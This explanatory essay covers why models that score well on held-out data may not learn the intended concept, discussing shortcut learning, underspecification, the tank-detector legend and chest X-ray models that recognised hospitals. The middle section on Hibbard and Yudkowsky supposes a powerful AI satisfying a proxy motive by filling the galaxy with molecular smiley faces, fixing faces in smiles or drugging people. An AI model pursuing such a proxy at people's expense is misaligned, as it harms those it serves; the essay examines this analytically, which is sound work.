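# Why a model that does well on its training data may not have learned the intended concept

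## What supervised training rewards

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from examples labelled with answers. A developer who wants software that tells cows from camels, for example, collects photographs, pays someone to label each one "cow" or "camel", and runs a procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. Researchers have built pneumonia detectors for chest X-rays this way, and companies use the same method to train language models on written examples. Developers want the program to learn a particular distinction, the intended concept, and apply it to inputs that nobody has labelled. But they can measure only how often the program's answers match the labels they have. Because training rewards only those matches, a program can match the labels very well without having learned the concept.

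### The pipeline and its two risks

The pipeline is the whole procedure that produces a trained program, or model. It starts with inputs that someone has collected, each paired with a label, the recorded answer. The developer then picks a family of possible rules, such as a neural network, which has thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. Each setting of these numbers gives a different rule from input to answer. A loss function scores a rule's output against the label. In classification, the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded answer, so a confident wrong answer adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one. Training changes the numbers in small steps that lower the average loss on the training examples. Finally, the developer tests the model on held-out examples, which were set aside at random before training.

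Without the held-out test, a high training score would mean little, because a program can reach perfect accuracy on its training examples by memorising them and looking up the answers, and then do no better than guessing on a new one (*Generalization in Classification*, Dive into Deep Learning). *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls the split into training and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the American defence research agency DARPA, a main funder of early AI, had seen too many grand promises fail, so in the late 1980s it began to judge projects on concrete learning problems, with public training data and a score on unseen examples.

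Let P stand for the distribution that produced the examples: the long-run frequency with which this way of gathering inputs and recording labels turns up each pair of input X and label Y. P depends on the camera, the season, the website and the person doing the marking. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define the predictive risk of a rule f as its expected loss on P. Call it the pipeline risk:

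R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where (X, Y) comes from P.

The people who set the task care about a different number. Let c(X) be the answer that the intended concept gives for X, and let Q be the distribution of inputs that the model meets in use. The task risk is the probability of an error by that standard:

T(f) = Pr[f(X) ≠ c(X)], where X comes from Q.

In the comparisons below, ℓ counts errors, so both risks are error rates. Nobody computes T during training, because that would require correct answers for inputs that have not arrived yet.

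### What a held-out test guarantees

The held-out score estimates pipeline risk, and Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions under which the estimate is very good: the test data are independent of the model, the test examples are drawn independently from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. Each test example then behaves like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "error" with probability R(f), so estimating R(f) is the well-studied problem of estimating a coin's bias.

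By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the measured error rate of one fixed classifier on n test examples differs from its true error rate by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²) (Bloch, Davenport and Romberg, 2024). Setting this bound equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) (Chan, 2020). With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, so a measured accuracy of 95% puts the true accuracy on P between roughly 93.6% and 96.4%, with 95% confidence. The bound holds for any distribution P and however complicated the network is.

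The word "fixed" matters because, as Dive into Deep Learning warns, a developer who scores twenty models on the same test set may be unable to rule out a misleading score for at least one of them. Designing the next model after seeing the last one's result is worse, since information about the test set has then leaked into the design. Fresh test data from P solves both problems.

The inequality has another limitation, which fresh data from P do not remove. Every quantity in it refers to P, so it gives no information about any other distribution, and it would hold just as well if the labels were systematically wrong. D'Amour and colleagues describe the test as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from P, and it covers nothing else. Random splitting also hides information that a developer would want. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues,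 2019) describes shuffling as "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us", and gives the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the compilers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. This removed the evidence of which patterns stay the same from one writer to the next.

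### The argument

1. Training searches a family of rules for one with low average loss on the training examples.
2. The training examples and the held-out examples both come from P.
3. The loss and the test score therefore measure pipeline risk, give or take sampling error. Two rules with equal pipeline risk earn equal credit.
4. The people who set the task want low task risk.
5. Low pipeline risk brings low task risk only under further conditions: on the inputs met in use, on the labels, and on which of several equally good rules training returns.
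6. Neither the loss nor the held-out score tests those conditions. A good score is therefore compatible with a model that has not learned the intended concept.

A good score eliminates an enormous number of bad rules, and the model may well have learned the intended one, but the score alone does not show that it did. Freiesleben and Zezulka reach a similar position from the theory of psychological testing, where a score supports a claim about an ability only together with stated assumptions. They ask researchers to name these assumptions and offer evidence for them.

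A model may do well on its training data without learning the intended concept for three reasons. The training data may differ from the data the model is used on, as when a developer trains on photographs from one country and sells the software in another. The labels may not match the concept, as when a hurried annotator enters the wrong ones. Or several rules may fit the training data equally well but give different answers in use.

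An inequality limits how much the data and the labels can raise T(f) above R(f). Let L be the probability, on P, that the label differs from the concept's answer, and let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs. Then T(f) ≤ R(f) + L + D. This holds because a rule can disagree with the concept on P only where it disagrees with the label or the label disagrees with the concept, and moving from P to Q changes the probability that the rule disagrees with the concept by at most D. Ties add nothing to the gap for any particular rule, but they leave open which rule the developer gets. If P and Q gave every set of inputs the same probability and every label were correct, tied rules would also have equal task risk, so it would not matter which one the developer got.

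### Cows, camels and the best rule on P

Suppose that cows and camels are equally common in the photographs and that every label is correct. Most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the background agrees with the animal in 95% of photos. The animal's shape is the intended feature, the property that people take to make the label correct. But some animals are distant or half hidden, and the best rule based on shape is right in only 90% of photos. The two cues err independently. Multiplying the probabilities gives four cases:

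| Background cue | Shape cue | Share of photos |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85.5% |
| right | wrong | 9.5% |
| wrong | right | 4.5% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.5% |

The background and shape cues conflict in 14% of photos, and the background is right in about 68% of those. The most accurate rule on P therefore follows the background in every conflict. Because both cues give the same answer in all other photos, its answers are identical to those of a rule that ignores the animal, and it is right 95% of the time. Shape affects only the confidence. A model with the lowest possible cross-entropy would give "cow" a probability of about 99% when a cow's outline appears on grass, and 68% when a camel's outline does.

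On photos where animals stand on grass or sand at random, the background rule scores 50%. Where the association is reversed, with cows on sand and camels on grass in 95% of photos, it scores 5%. The shape rule scores 90% in both settings, as it does on the original photos. For the background rule, the inequality above holds with equality. If only the backgrounds change, reducing the agreement between background and animal from 95% to 50% makes D equal to 0.45, and the rule's error rises by the same amount, from 5% to 50%.

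A bigger test set would not help the developer. With 10,000 held-out photos, the margins of error around 95% and 90% do not overlap, so the developer could correctly conclude, with high confidence, that the background rule does better on P.

The preference depends on how often the background agrees with the label. At 95% agreement, the odds that the background is right are 19 to 1, against 9 to 1 for the shape. At 90% the odds are equal, and below 90% the preference flips. At 85%, the shape is right and the background wrong in 13.5% of all photos, and the reverse is true in only 8.5%, so the best rule follows the shape. The best rule changes because the animals were photographed in different places, even though the animals and the concept are the same.

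The 95% case is a structural conflict, meaning that the rule that scores best on data from the training distribution is not the intended one. D'Amour and colleagues cite the example of a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information outside the picture, so the best predictor on the training distribution has to use it. In deployment the ink would be missing, because the network is supposed to help form that judgement.

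Arjovsky and colleagues introduced their version of the cow-and-camel example as a thought experiment, although *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) retells it as being about a network that Beery and colleagues had trained. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) instead gives an illustration with three photographs, in which a commercial image-tagging service gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for an animal in an Alpine pasture but left "cow" out of its top five tags for cows on a beach. The paper's main experiment used images from cameras that wildlife biologists leave in fixed places. A network misclassified 19.06% of animal images at the locations it was trained on and 41.04% at new locations in the same region. Cropping the images to the animal lowered these figures to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error still more than doubled at new locations. Lighting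 and camera type also change with location, so the experiment measures the effect of a new location without isolating the effect of the background.

Arjovsky and colleagues used MNIST to make an artificial task that tests a trained network when only the shortcut changes. They sorted digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicted the label correctly 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green so that colour agreed with the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of another. Ordinary training produced a network with 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on a test set where colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time. A network trained on grey copies scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test. Their own method, which looks for features that allow the same classifier to be the best one for every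 training set, reached 66.9% on the test set with reversed colours. It needs training data separated by source, with a misleading correlation whose strength varies between sources. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) builds the same condition into experiments on text.

### When several rules tie

It is debatable how often real tasks contain a structural conflict. In the dialogue between two graduate students that ends Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, one student argues that image labelling is mostly safe. Ordinary training has a good chance of success there, the student says, because people label the pictures by looking at them, and combining several annotators' labels makes the result almost a fixed function of the pixels. D'Amour and colleagues accept much of this, writing that in many perception tasks the relevant features alone are enough to recover the label with high certainty.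 In the example, if the shape rule were right in 99% of photos, it would do better than the background rule, which is right in 95%, and there would be no conflict.

Even when the intended rule gets the top score in training, other rules may tie with it. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, every camel stands on sand, and every outline is clear. Background and shape then each predict the label perfectly. The data determine the answers for cows on grass and camels on sand, but not for cows on sand or camels on grass. Four rules based on these cues therefore score 100%. One follows the shape, one follows the background, one calls every mismatched animal a cow, and one calls every mismatched animal a camel. All four would still score 100% on any number of further photographs from P. The often-repeated story of a tank detector that learned to detect the weather instead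 of tanks describes the same problem.

This is underspecification, in which many rules score equally well on the pipeline's data. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish it from structural conflict by what each predicts. Two models from the same pipeline should share the same defect under a structural conflict, but under underspecification they may behave quite differently in use, since details such as the random starting values can decide which of the tied rules each model learns. The group tested this second prediction by retraining standard models. A developer with an underspecified pipeline can add a requirement that favours the intended rule without lowering held-out accuracy. Under the structural conflict in the 95% version of the cow example, requiring the model to use shape lowers test accuracy by five points.

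When several rules fit the training data equally well, the one a model learns depends on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning procedure prefer one of those rules over the others. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traces inductive bias to four components: the network's architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimisation method. (The paper includes the data because they affect how easy each rule is to learn. The definition used here holds the data fixed.) In a small demonstration, the researchers trained a standard three-layer fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the objects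 to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned where each object appears. Position, shape and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) would all have solved the training set. *Shortcuts*, the researchers' popular account of the same work in The Gradient, concludes that there is no reason to expect a network to prefer shape. That is true of the data alone, but the architecture here favoured position, because every unit in the first layer of a fully connected network has a separate weight for each pixel location. The researchers say that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have used this shortcut.

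### Four classes of decision rule

Geirhos and colleagues arrange the possibilities as four nested classes, each inside the one before:

1. All possible decision rules, most of which solve nothing. "Answer *star* if any pixel is white" is one, since moons contain white pixels too.
2. Rules that solve the training data. Some rely on peculiarities of the particular training images and fail on new ones from the same source.
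3. Rules that also solve a held-out test. The position rule and the pixel-counting rule belong here.
4. The intended solution, which also works when the test data differ from the training data in ways that leave the right answer unchanged.

A shortcut is a rule that passes the held-out test by using something other than the intended features, which places it in the third class but outside the fourth. The held-out test separates the second class from the third. To separate the third from the fourth, a developer needs a shifted test, which uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as stars and moons of random size. A single shifted test excludes only the shortcuts that fail on it. Random sizes make pixel counting fail but don't affect the position rule. The researchers acknowledge that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder", though people usually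 have firm expectations.

The nesting fits ties better than structural conflicts because it places the intended solution among the rules that do well on the held-out test. The shape rule is one of those rules when both cues predict the label perfectly in training. In the 95% version of the example, it scores five points below the background rule, so a developer who kept only the top scorers would discard it.

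### Training only approximates its objective

Training at best comes close to the rule with the lowest pipeline risk, although the argument so far has assumed that it finds that rule. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) divides the shortfall into the three standard errors. Approximation error arises because the chosen family of rules may not contain the best one. Estimation error arises because training uses a finite sample in place of P, and optimisation error arises because the procedure stops before it reaches the lowest loss on that sample. Optimisation error can be negative, contrary to the paper's claim that none of the three can be. Stopping early can lower the loss on new examples from P while leaving the training loss higher, which is one reason developers do it.

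Because of these errors, inductive bias matters even when the intended rule fits the training data best. Suppose shape predicts the label in every photograph, while background still does so in only 95% of them. A flawless search would find the shape rule, but a network that has learned to use the background has little error left to remove. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) notes that background colour is an easy signal to use and "barely hurts the loss". Geirhos and colleagues add that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor, and that the usual optimisation methods favour simple functions. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the cow-and-camel case into a synthetic benchmark. The background agrees with the animal with probability 0.95, 0.97 or 0.99, depending on the training set, while the animal's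 own features are perfectly reliable but enter at a hundredth of the scale of the background's.

A better optimiser would bring the model closer to the lowest pipeline risk. This helps when the intended rule attains that risk, but does harm in a structural conflict, where a different rule attains it. Maier and colleagues therefore treat imperfect optimisation and the choice of objective as separate problems. Even a model that satisfied its objective perfectly would have satisfied a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wanted.

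## The tank detector and the smile detector: where the argument comes from

People in AI told the story of the tank detector for decades, usually without a source. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, from *Magical Categories* (2008), the US Army wanted a neural network that could find camouflaged tanks. The researchers had 200 photographs, half of tanks among trees and half of trees alone. They trained the network on 50 of each until it classified them all correctly, and it then classified the other 100 correctly too. The Pentagon ran its own tests, found that the network did no better than chance, and soon returned it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

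The perfect score on new photographs ruled out memorisation. But the weather and the tank predicted the label equally well, so this is a case of underspecification.

Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, concludes that even the slightest difference in context between the training problems and the real ones removes any statistical guarantee. That claim is too strong if "slightest" means that few inputs change, since the error rate can then rise only slightly. The change in the tank story was large. If the Pentagon photographed tanks and empty woods in all weathers, about half of its photographs showed combinations missing from the training set, and a weather detector would be wrong on exactly those photographs.

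### Whether it happened

Yudkowsky never found a first-hand report, and a note to his later chapter *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012) says that the story may be apocryphal. In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), Jeff Kaufman traced it to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a legend. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI, repeated the passage almost word for word in a book that year but dropped the word "legend". The weather in the Dreyfus version is the reverse of Yudkowsky's, with the tanks in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud.

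The essayist Gwern collected many more versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, and they differ in most details. They are set in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the Gulf War. The network relies on clouds, shadows, the time of day or how the film was developed. In some versions it fails on ordinary held-out photographs, which would suggest that it memorised its training data, a different fault from learning the wrong cue. One man remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network.

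The earliest trace of the tank story is a recollection by Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who worked on machine vision in the 1960s. In 2013 he wrote to Yudkowsky that he was the source of the story. About half a century earlier, he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where someone presented a network trained to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said after the talk that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but he did not claim that anyone checked this.

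The talk may have concerned work at the Philco Corporation, where Kanal and Randall (1964), in *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*, used a two-level statistical classifier to detect targets in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports, which kept the group from publishing its results. Gwern conjectures that Fredkin heard this group speak, that listeners retold his question as a finding, and that secrecy kept anyone from correcting them. No document confirms the link. Neither the 1964 paper nor Kanal's recollection mentions a failure, and the group's preprocessing reduced photographs to something like outlines, which would have removed most of the differences in overall brightness that Fredkin suspected.

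Gwern therefore calls the story an urban legend. This conclusion rests largely on a lack of evidence. A classified failure would leave few traces, but after fifty years one would expect a declassified report or a participant willing to talk.

The same kind of failure has certainly happened elsewhere. Gwern quotes Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whose group built a classifier for 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect the output, showed that it was using the bubbles and not the insects to classify the images.

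Gwern still thinks the tank story exaggerates the danger. Developers now commonly standardise the brightness of images, train on altered copies of them, and start from networks already trained on a million varied photographs. Complete failure also seems unusual. In a 2011 comparison by Torralba and Efros, a car classifier's score fell from 57% on the standard image collection it was trained on to 36% on another. This was a serious loss, but the classifier could still find some cars.

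### Hibbard's proposal and the molecular smiley faces

Yudkowsky used the tank story to argue against a plan by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Hibbard had argued that laws for robots would always be ambiguous, and that designers should instead give intelligent machines values to guide their learning. Designers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as a motive, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine had just done. Hibbard saw some of the risks. He warned, for example, that a machine built to maximise average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people.

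Yudkowsky asked in a draft chapter circulated in 2006 whether a network trained on smiling faces would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If it did, a superintelligent machine with that network as its motive might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky later presented the problem as two small datasets. The first has three smiles labelled positive, and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car labelled negative. The second, which the machine encounters once it is far more capable, contains a new human smile and two molecular smiley faces. A rule that accepts only the human smile and a rule that accepts all three both fit the first dataset perfectly.

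Hibbard (2006) argued in *Reply to AIRisk* that the scenario contradicts itself, because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to distinguish a smiley face from a person. He also objected to the comparison with the Army's network. His proposal relied on reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a program learns from rewards instead of recorded answers. Many algorithms could implement that framework, so he thought a flaw in one simple kind of network proved nothing about it.

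In a mailing-list message of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky answered that telling two images apart is a different task from classifying them. Any program can tell a photograph of a tank from a photograph of a forest by comparing their pixels. Which one counts as a positive example depends on what somebody wants, and the image contains no tag that records this. He imagined developers who wanted a cloudy-day detector, gave a slightly different algorithm the same photographs with the same labels, and found to their dismay that it had learned to detect tanks. To them, that network would look just as stupid as the one in the original story.

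Hibbard replied three days later and accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than "recognize". But he wrote that people agree very widely on what counts as a human being, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as they do if it learns classifications by being rewarded for agreeing with them. By then he had also given up hard-wired recognition. In a design he had published in 2004, agreement from people would keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness, and whatever the machine currently recognised as happiness would reinforce its behaviour.

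If a smile detector keeps receiving labels, it will get one for a molecular smiley face soon after first encountering such a face, and the two rules will no longer fit the data equally well. Gwern makes a similar point about ordinary software, where mistakes caused by a biased dataset supply new examples for the next round of training. So the smiley-face scenario also requires that correction stops or comes too late. Hibbard's 2001 design ruled out later correction by hard-wiring the recogniser. For the later design, Yudkowsky had to argue from timing in his first reply of 6 June 2006. He argued that a young machine cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody tells it that they do not count, and by the time it can make them it is too powerful for a few human frowns to matter. This argument depends on a claim about how machines gain power, which the datasets alone do not establish.

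Yudkowsky also objected that even a machine that recognised human smiles perfectly could satisfy its motive by fixing people's faces in permanent smiles. The machine would have learned the concept "smile" correctly, and the mistake would lie with the designers who chose smiles as a proxy for happiness. He thought the 2004 design only moved this problem from smiles to expressions of agreement.

### Counting the concepts

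Yudkowsky supported his claim about classification by counting the possible images and concepts. A 256-by-256 image has 65,536 pixels. If each pixel is either black or white, there are 2^65536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. A concept, for this purpose, is any way of sorting all of these images into positive and negative instances. Each image can be either positive or negative, so there are 2^(2^65536) possible concepts.

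In a smaller case, with images of 2 by 2 pixels, there are 16 possible images and therefore 2^16, or 65,536, possible concepts. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining concepts, so labels for ten different images leave 2^6, or 64. Each of the six unlabelled images is included in 32 of these concepts and excluded from the other 32, because every concept has a counterpart that differs from it only on that image. The labels therefore give no reason to prefer either answer for any image outside the training set. The same is true at full size, which is why Yudkowsky says that a learner without inductive bias would need to see all 2^65536 images with their labels.

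This proves that data alone cannot determine a concept. Predicting what an actual learner will do also requires knowing how strongly it favours each of the remaining concepts. If it favoured them all equally, it would guess at random on every new image, which real networks do not do. Even the network in the tank story labelled 100 new photographs correctly, which random guessing would achieve about once in 10^30 attempts. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made this objection in their 2024 critique of counting arguments in AI safety, arguing that the same style of counting would lead us to expect that neural networks never generalise.

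The count also includes many disagreements that would never matter. Almost all of the 2^65536 images look like random speckle, and two concepts that differ only on speckle are equivalent for anyone who photographs tanks. Setting aside these concepts and the ones no network would ever learn leaves a handful of simple rules in the tank story, including "tank" and "cloudy day". Suppose a learner gives the weather rule three times the weight of the tank rule and gives everything else almost none. When shown a tank in sunshine, it will follow the weather rule with probability 75%. If the weights are reversed, that probability is 25%. The number of possible concepts is the same in both cases, so it doesn't explain the difference.

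Yudkowsky's own conclusion is compatible with this. He writes that the choice between the two smile rules depends on how the AI performs induction, and that its bias "may not match what the user has in mind". Whether it does match has to be checked separately for each learner and data set.

### Grue

Philosophers knew about this problem before anyone trained a tank detector. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either examined before a certain future date and green, or not examined before then and blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well but lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

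Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the vocabulary one starts with. For speakers who start with "green" and "blue", the definition of "grue" mentions a date and the definition of "green" does not. Goodman added the word "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so for that speaker "green" is the complicated word. Goodman thought that we prefer "green" because people have used it successfully in many past predictions.

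Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus drew a similar moral from the tank story. They observed that puzzles asking for the next number in a sequence have more than one possible answer, but most people agree on which is reasonable. A network that generalises in a way we don't expect may have been using a different definition of "reasonable" all along. They concluded that a network would need the size, architecture and even socialisation of a human brain to generalise as we do. That condition now looks too strong, since networks built very differently from brains sort most ordinary photographs as people do.

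The comparison with grue only partly fits the tank story. "Cloudy day" is an ordinary concept, so a learner that avoided artificial concepts like "grue" could still settle on it. The tank problem is also easier to fix. No observation made before the date in grue's definition can distinguish green from grue, but a few photographs of tanks in sunshine would have shown that the detector was responding to the weather.

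### When a model already has the concept

Language models have changed this argument. Models since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, can explain why a molecular smiley face is not a happy person, or why drugging everyone would not count as making people happy. In a 2023 post on what he called the historical value misspecification argument, Matthew Barnett argued that this ability weakens older claims about how hard it is to convey human values to a machine.

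The objection is good and goes further than the point Yudkowsky had conceded to Hibbard. A model that answers "no" when asked whether the smiley face is a smile of happiness has classified the case as people do, which is more than telling two pictures apart. The objection also bears on Yudkowsky's argument that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could never teach a machine whether switching off life support is murder, because nobody then had to think about life support. Pictures with two labels do lack that information, but a large collection of modern writing contains long disputes about that question and discussions of many cases that have never occurred.

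The usual reply is that a model can represent a concept without being guided by it. A small calculation shows how this can happen in supervised learning. Suppose a network computes two numbers for every photograph: t, which is +1 if there is a tank and −1 if there is none, and w, which is +2 under cloud and −2 in sunshine. A developer adds a final score, a·t + b·w, where a positive score means "tank", and trains only a and b on the photographs from the story, starting both at zero. Since tanks and clouds always occur together in these photographs, every training step changes b by twice as much as a, so b ends up equal to 2a. For a tank in sunshine, the score is then a − 4a, or −3a, and the network outputs "no tank" even though t is correct.

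If w had been ±½ instead, b would be half of a and the tank would have determined the model's answer. So the calculation shows only that a model can represent a concept without using it, and a developer who can ask a capable model whether a photograph shows a tank may avoid this version of the problem. Better understanding makes the intended rule available to training, but it doesn't determine whether the training examples select that rule.

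A learned target can also differ from the intended one in two ways. Imagine a system that cheers people up throughout training by telling jokes and listening to their troubles. It may be pursuing a single concept that resembles happiness but also covers people kept permanently on opiates. Or it may have no such concept among its aims, and its kindness may have come from several other aims that happened to balance in the training environment. In the first case, the remedy is to correct the concept in edge cases, including situations that only a more capable system could bring about. In the second, the designers would first have to get the system to aim at a single concept.

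The small tank network is closer to the second case. Its score adds evidence about the tank to evidence about the weather, and the weather determines the result in sunshine only because it has the larger weight. On a day of thin cloud, when w is 0, the same network would find every tank.

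## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital

No document confirms that the tank detector failed, but researchers have measured a similar fault in chest X-ray models, which recognised the hospital much as the tank detector supposedly recognised the weather. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in images from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They kept images from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care for an outside test.

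The share of images labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff take to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software that turned Mount Sinai's written reports into labels also counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so part of the difference may come from the labels rather than from how ill the patients were.

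The researchers scored each network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
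| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Networks trained at one hospital did worse at the other. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 images there had a pneumonia label.

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the two test sets combined, far better than the single-hospital networks, but it was no better than they were at ranking patients within NIH or within Mount Sinai. The improvement came from comparing patients in different hospitals. In the combined data, 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, against 20% of the images without it. Given pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without, a program that used only the hospital would rank 73% correctly and 2% wrongly, and would guess on the 25% in which both images came from the same hospital. That gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program.

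The images make the hospital easy to recognise. A separate network identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of Indiana images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place near the patient to mark left or right, but covering it would have done little to hide the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of an X-ray was enough to separate two pairs of public collections with 99.6% accuracy.

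### Why knowing the hospital lowers the loss

Zech and colleagues tested whether networks exploit differences in pneumonia prevalence between hospitals by building training sets that varied only in those differences. Each set had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, and 5% of all patients had pneumonia. The rate was 5% at both hospitals in the balanced set, while in the most uneven set it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH.

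If a network could detect nothing in the lungs and ignored the hospital, it would do best by giving every image a 5% probability of pneumonia, for an average cross-entropy loss of 0.199 (using natural logarithms). Recognising the hospital would not lower this loss in the balanced set. In the uneven set, the network could lower it to 0.165 by giving Mount Sinai images a probability of 9.9% and NIH images 0.1%. Training on the uneven set would therefore strengthen whatever features identify the hospital.

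Knowing the hospital improves predictions even for a network that can read the lungs. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease after seeing some evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more common that evidence is in people with the disease than in people without it. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in other patients. The shadow raises the probability of pneumonia to 52% at a hospital where 9.9% of patients have it, but to only 1% at a hospital where 0.1% do. A network that ignored the hospital would predict 34% at both, which is too low at the first and too high at the second, and would have a higher loss. The best rule on the pooled data therefore uses the hospital, which makes this a structural conflict like the 95% version of the cow example.

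The results were consistent with this reasoning. The AUC on held-out images from the two training hospitals rose from 0.739 with balanced data to 0.899 with the most uneven data, while the AUC in Indiana fell from 0.732 to 0.641. When NIH had the higher rate instead, the AUC was 0.849 on held-out images and 0.683 in Indiana. The evidence for the fall is weaker than the evidence for the rise because the 95% confidence intervals for the Indiana scores overlap.

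### COVID-19 images from two sources

Early in the pandemic, X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, and many research groups took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, combining 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative images from NIH. The source determines the label in such a collection, so a network could get a perfect score by recognising the source. They also built a collection from one Spanish region, with negative images from a single hospital and positive images from several hospitals at a different time.

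The networks in DeGrave and colleagues' study had AUCs of 0.995 and 0.992 on held-out images from the collections they were trained on. On images from the other collection, these fell to 0.70 and 0.76. Guessing would score 0.5, so the networks lost 60% and 47% of their advantage over guessing.

This fall in performance could have had other causes. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected people have normal X-rays, so the outside test may have been harder. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. It also remained when they used simpler networks.

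To find out what the networks were using, the researchers made saliency maps, which had also exposed the bubbles in Dietterich's insect pictures. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the image, or the diaphragm. The researchers then trained a pair of image-generating networks, one to make negative X-rays look positive and one to do the reverse. They trained each to produce images that another network could not distinguish from real ones, and to make changes that its partner could undo. The generators altered the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but also frequently altered the left-right markers and the borders. The original classifiers usually gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis.

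The researchers got more direct evidence by manually swapping the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size almost always had a smaller effect. The estimate for the positive image stayed at about 99%, so the network was also using other features.

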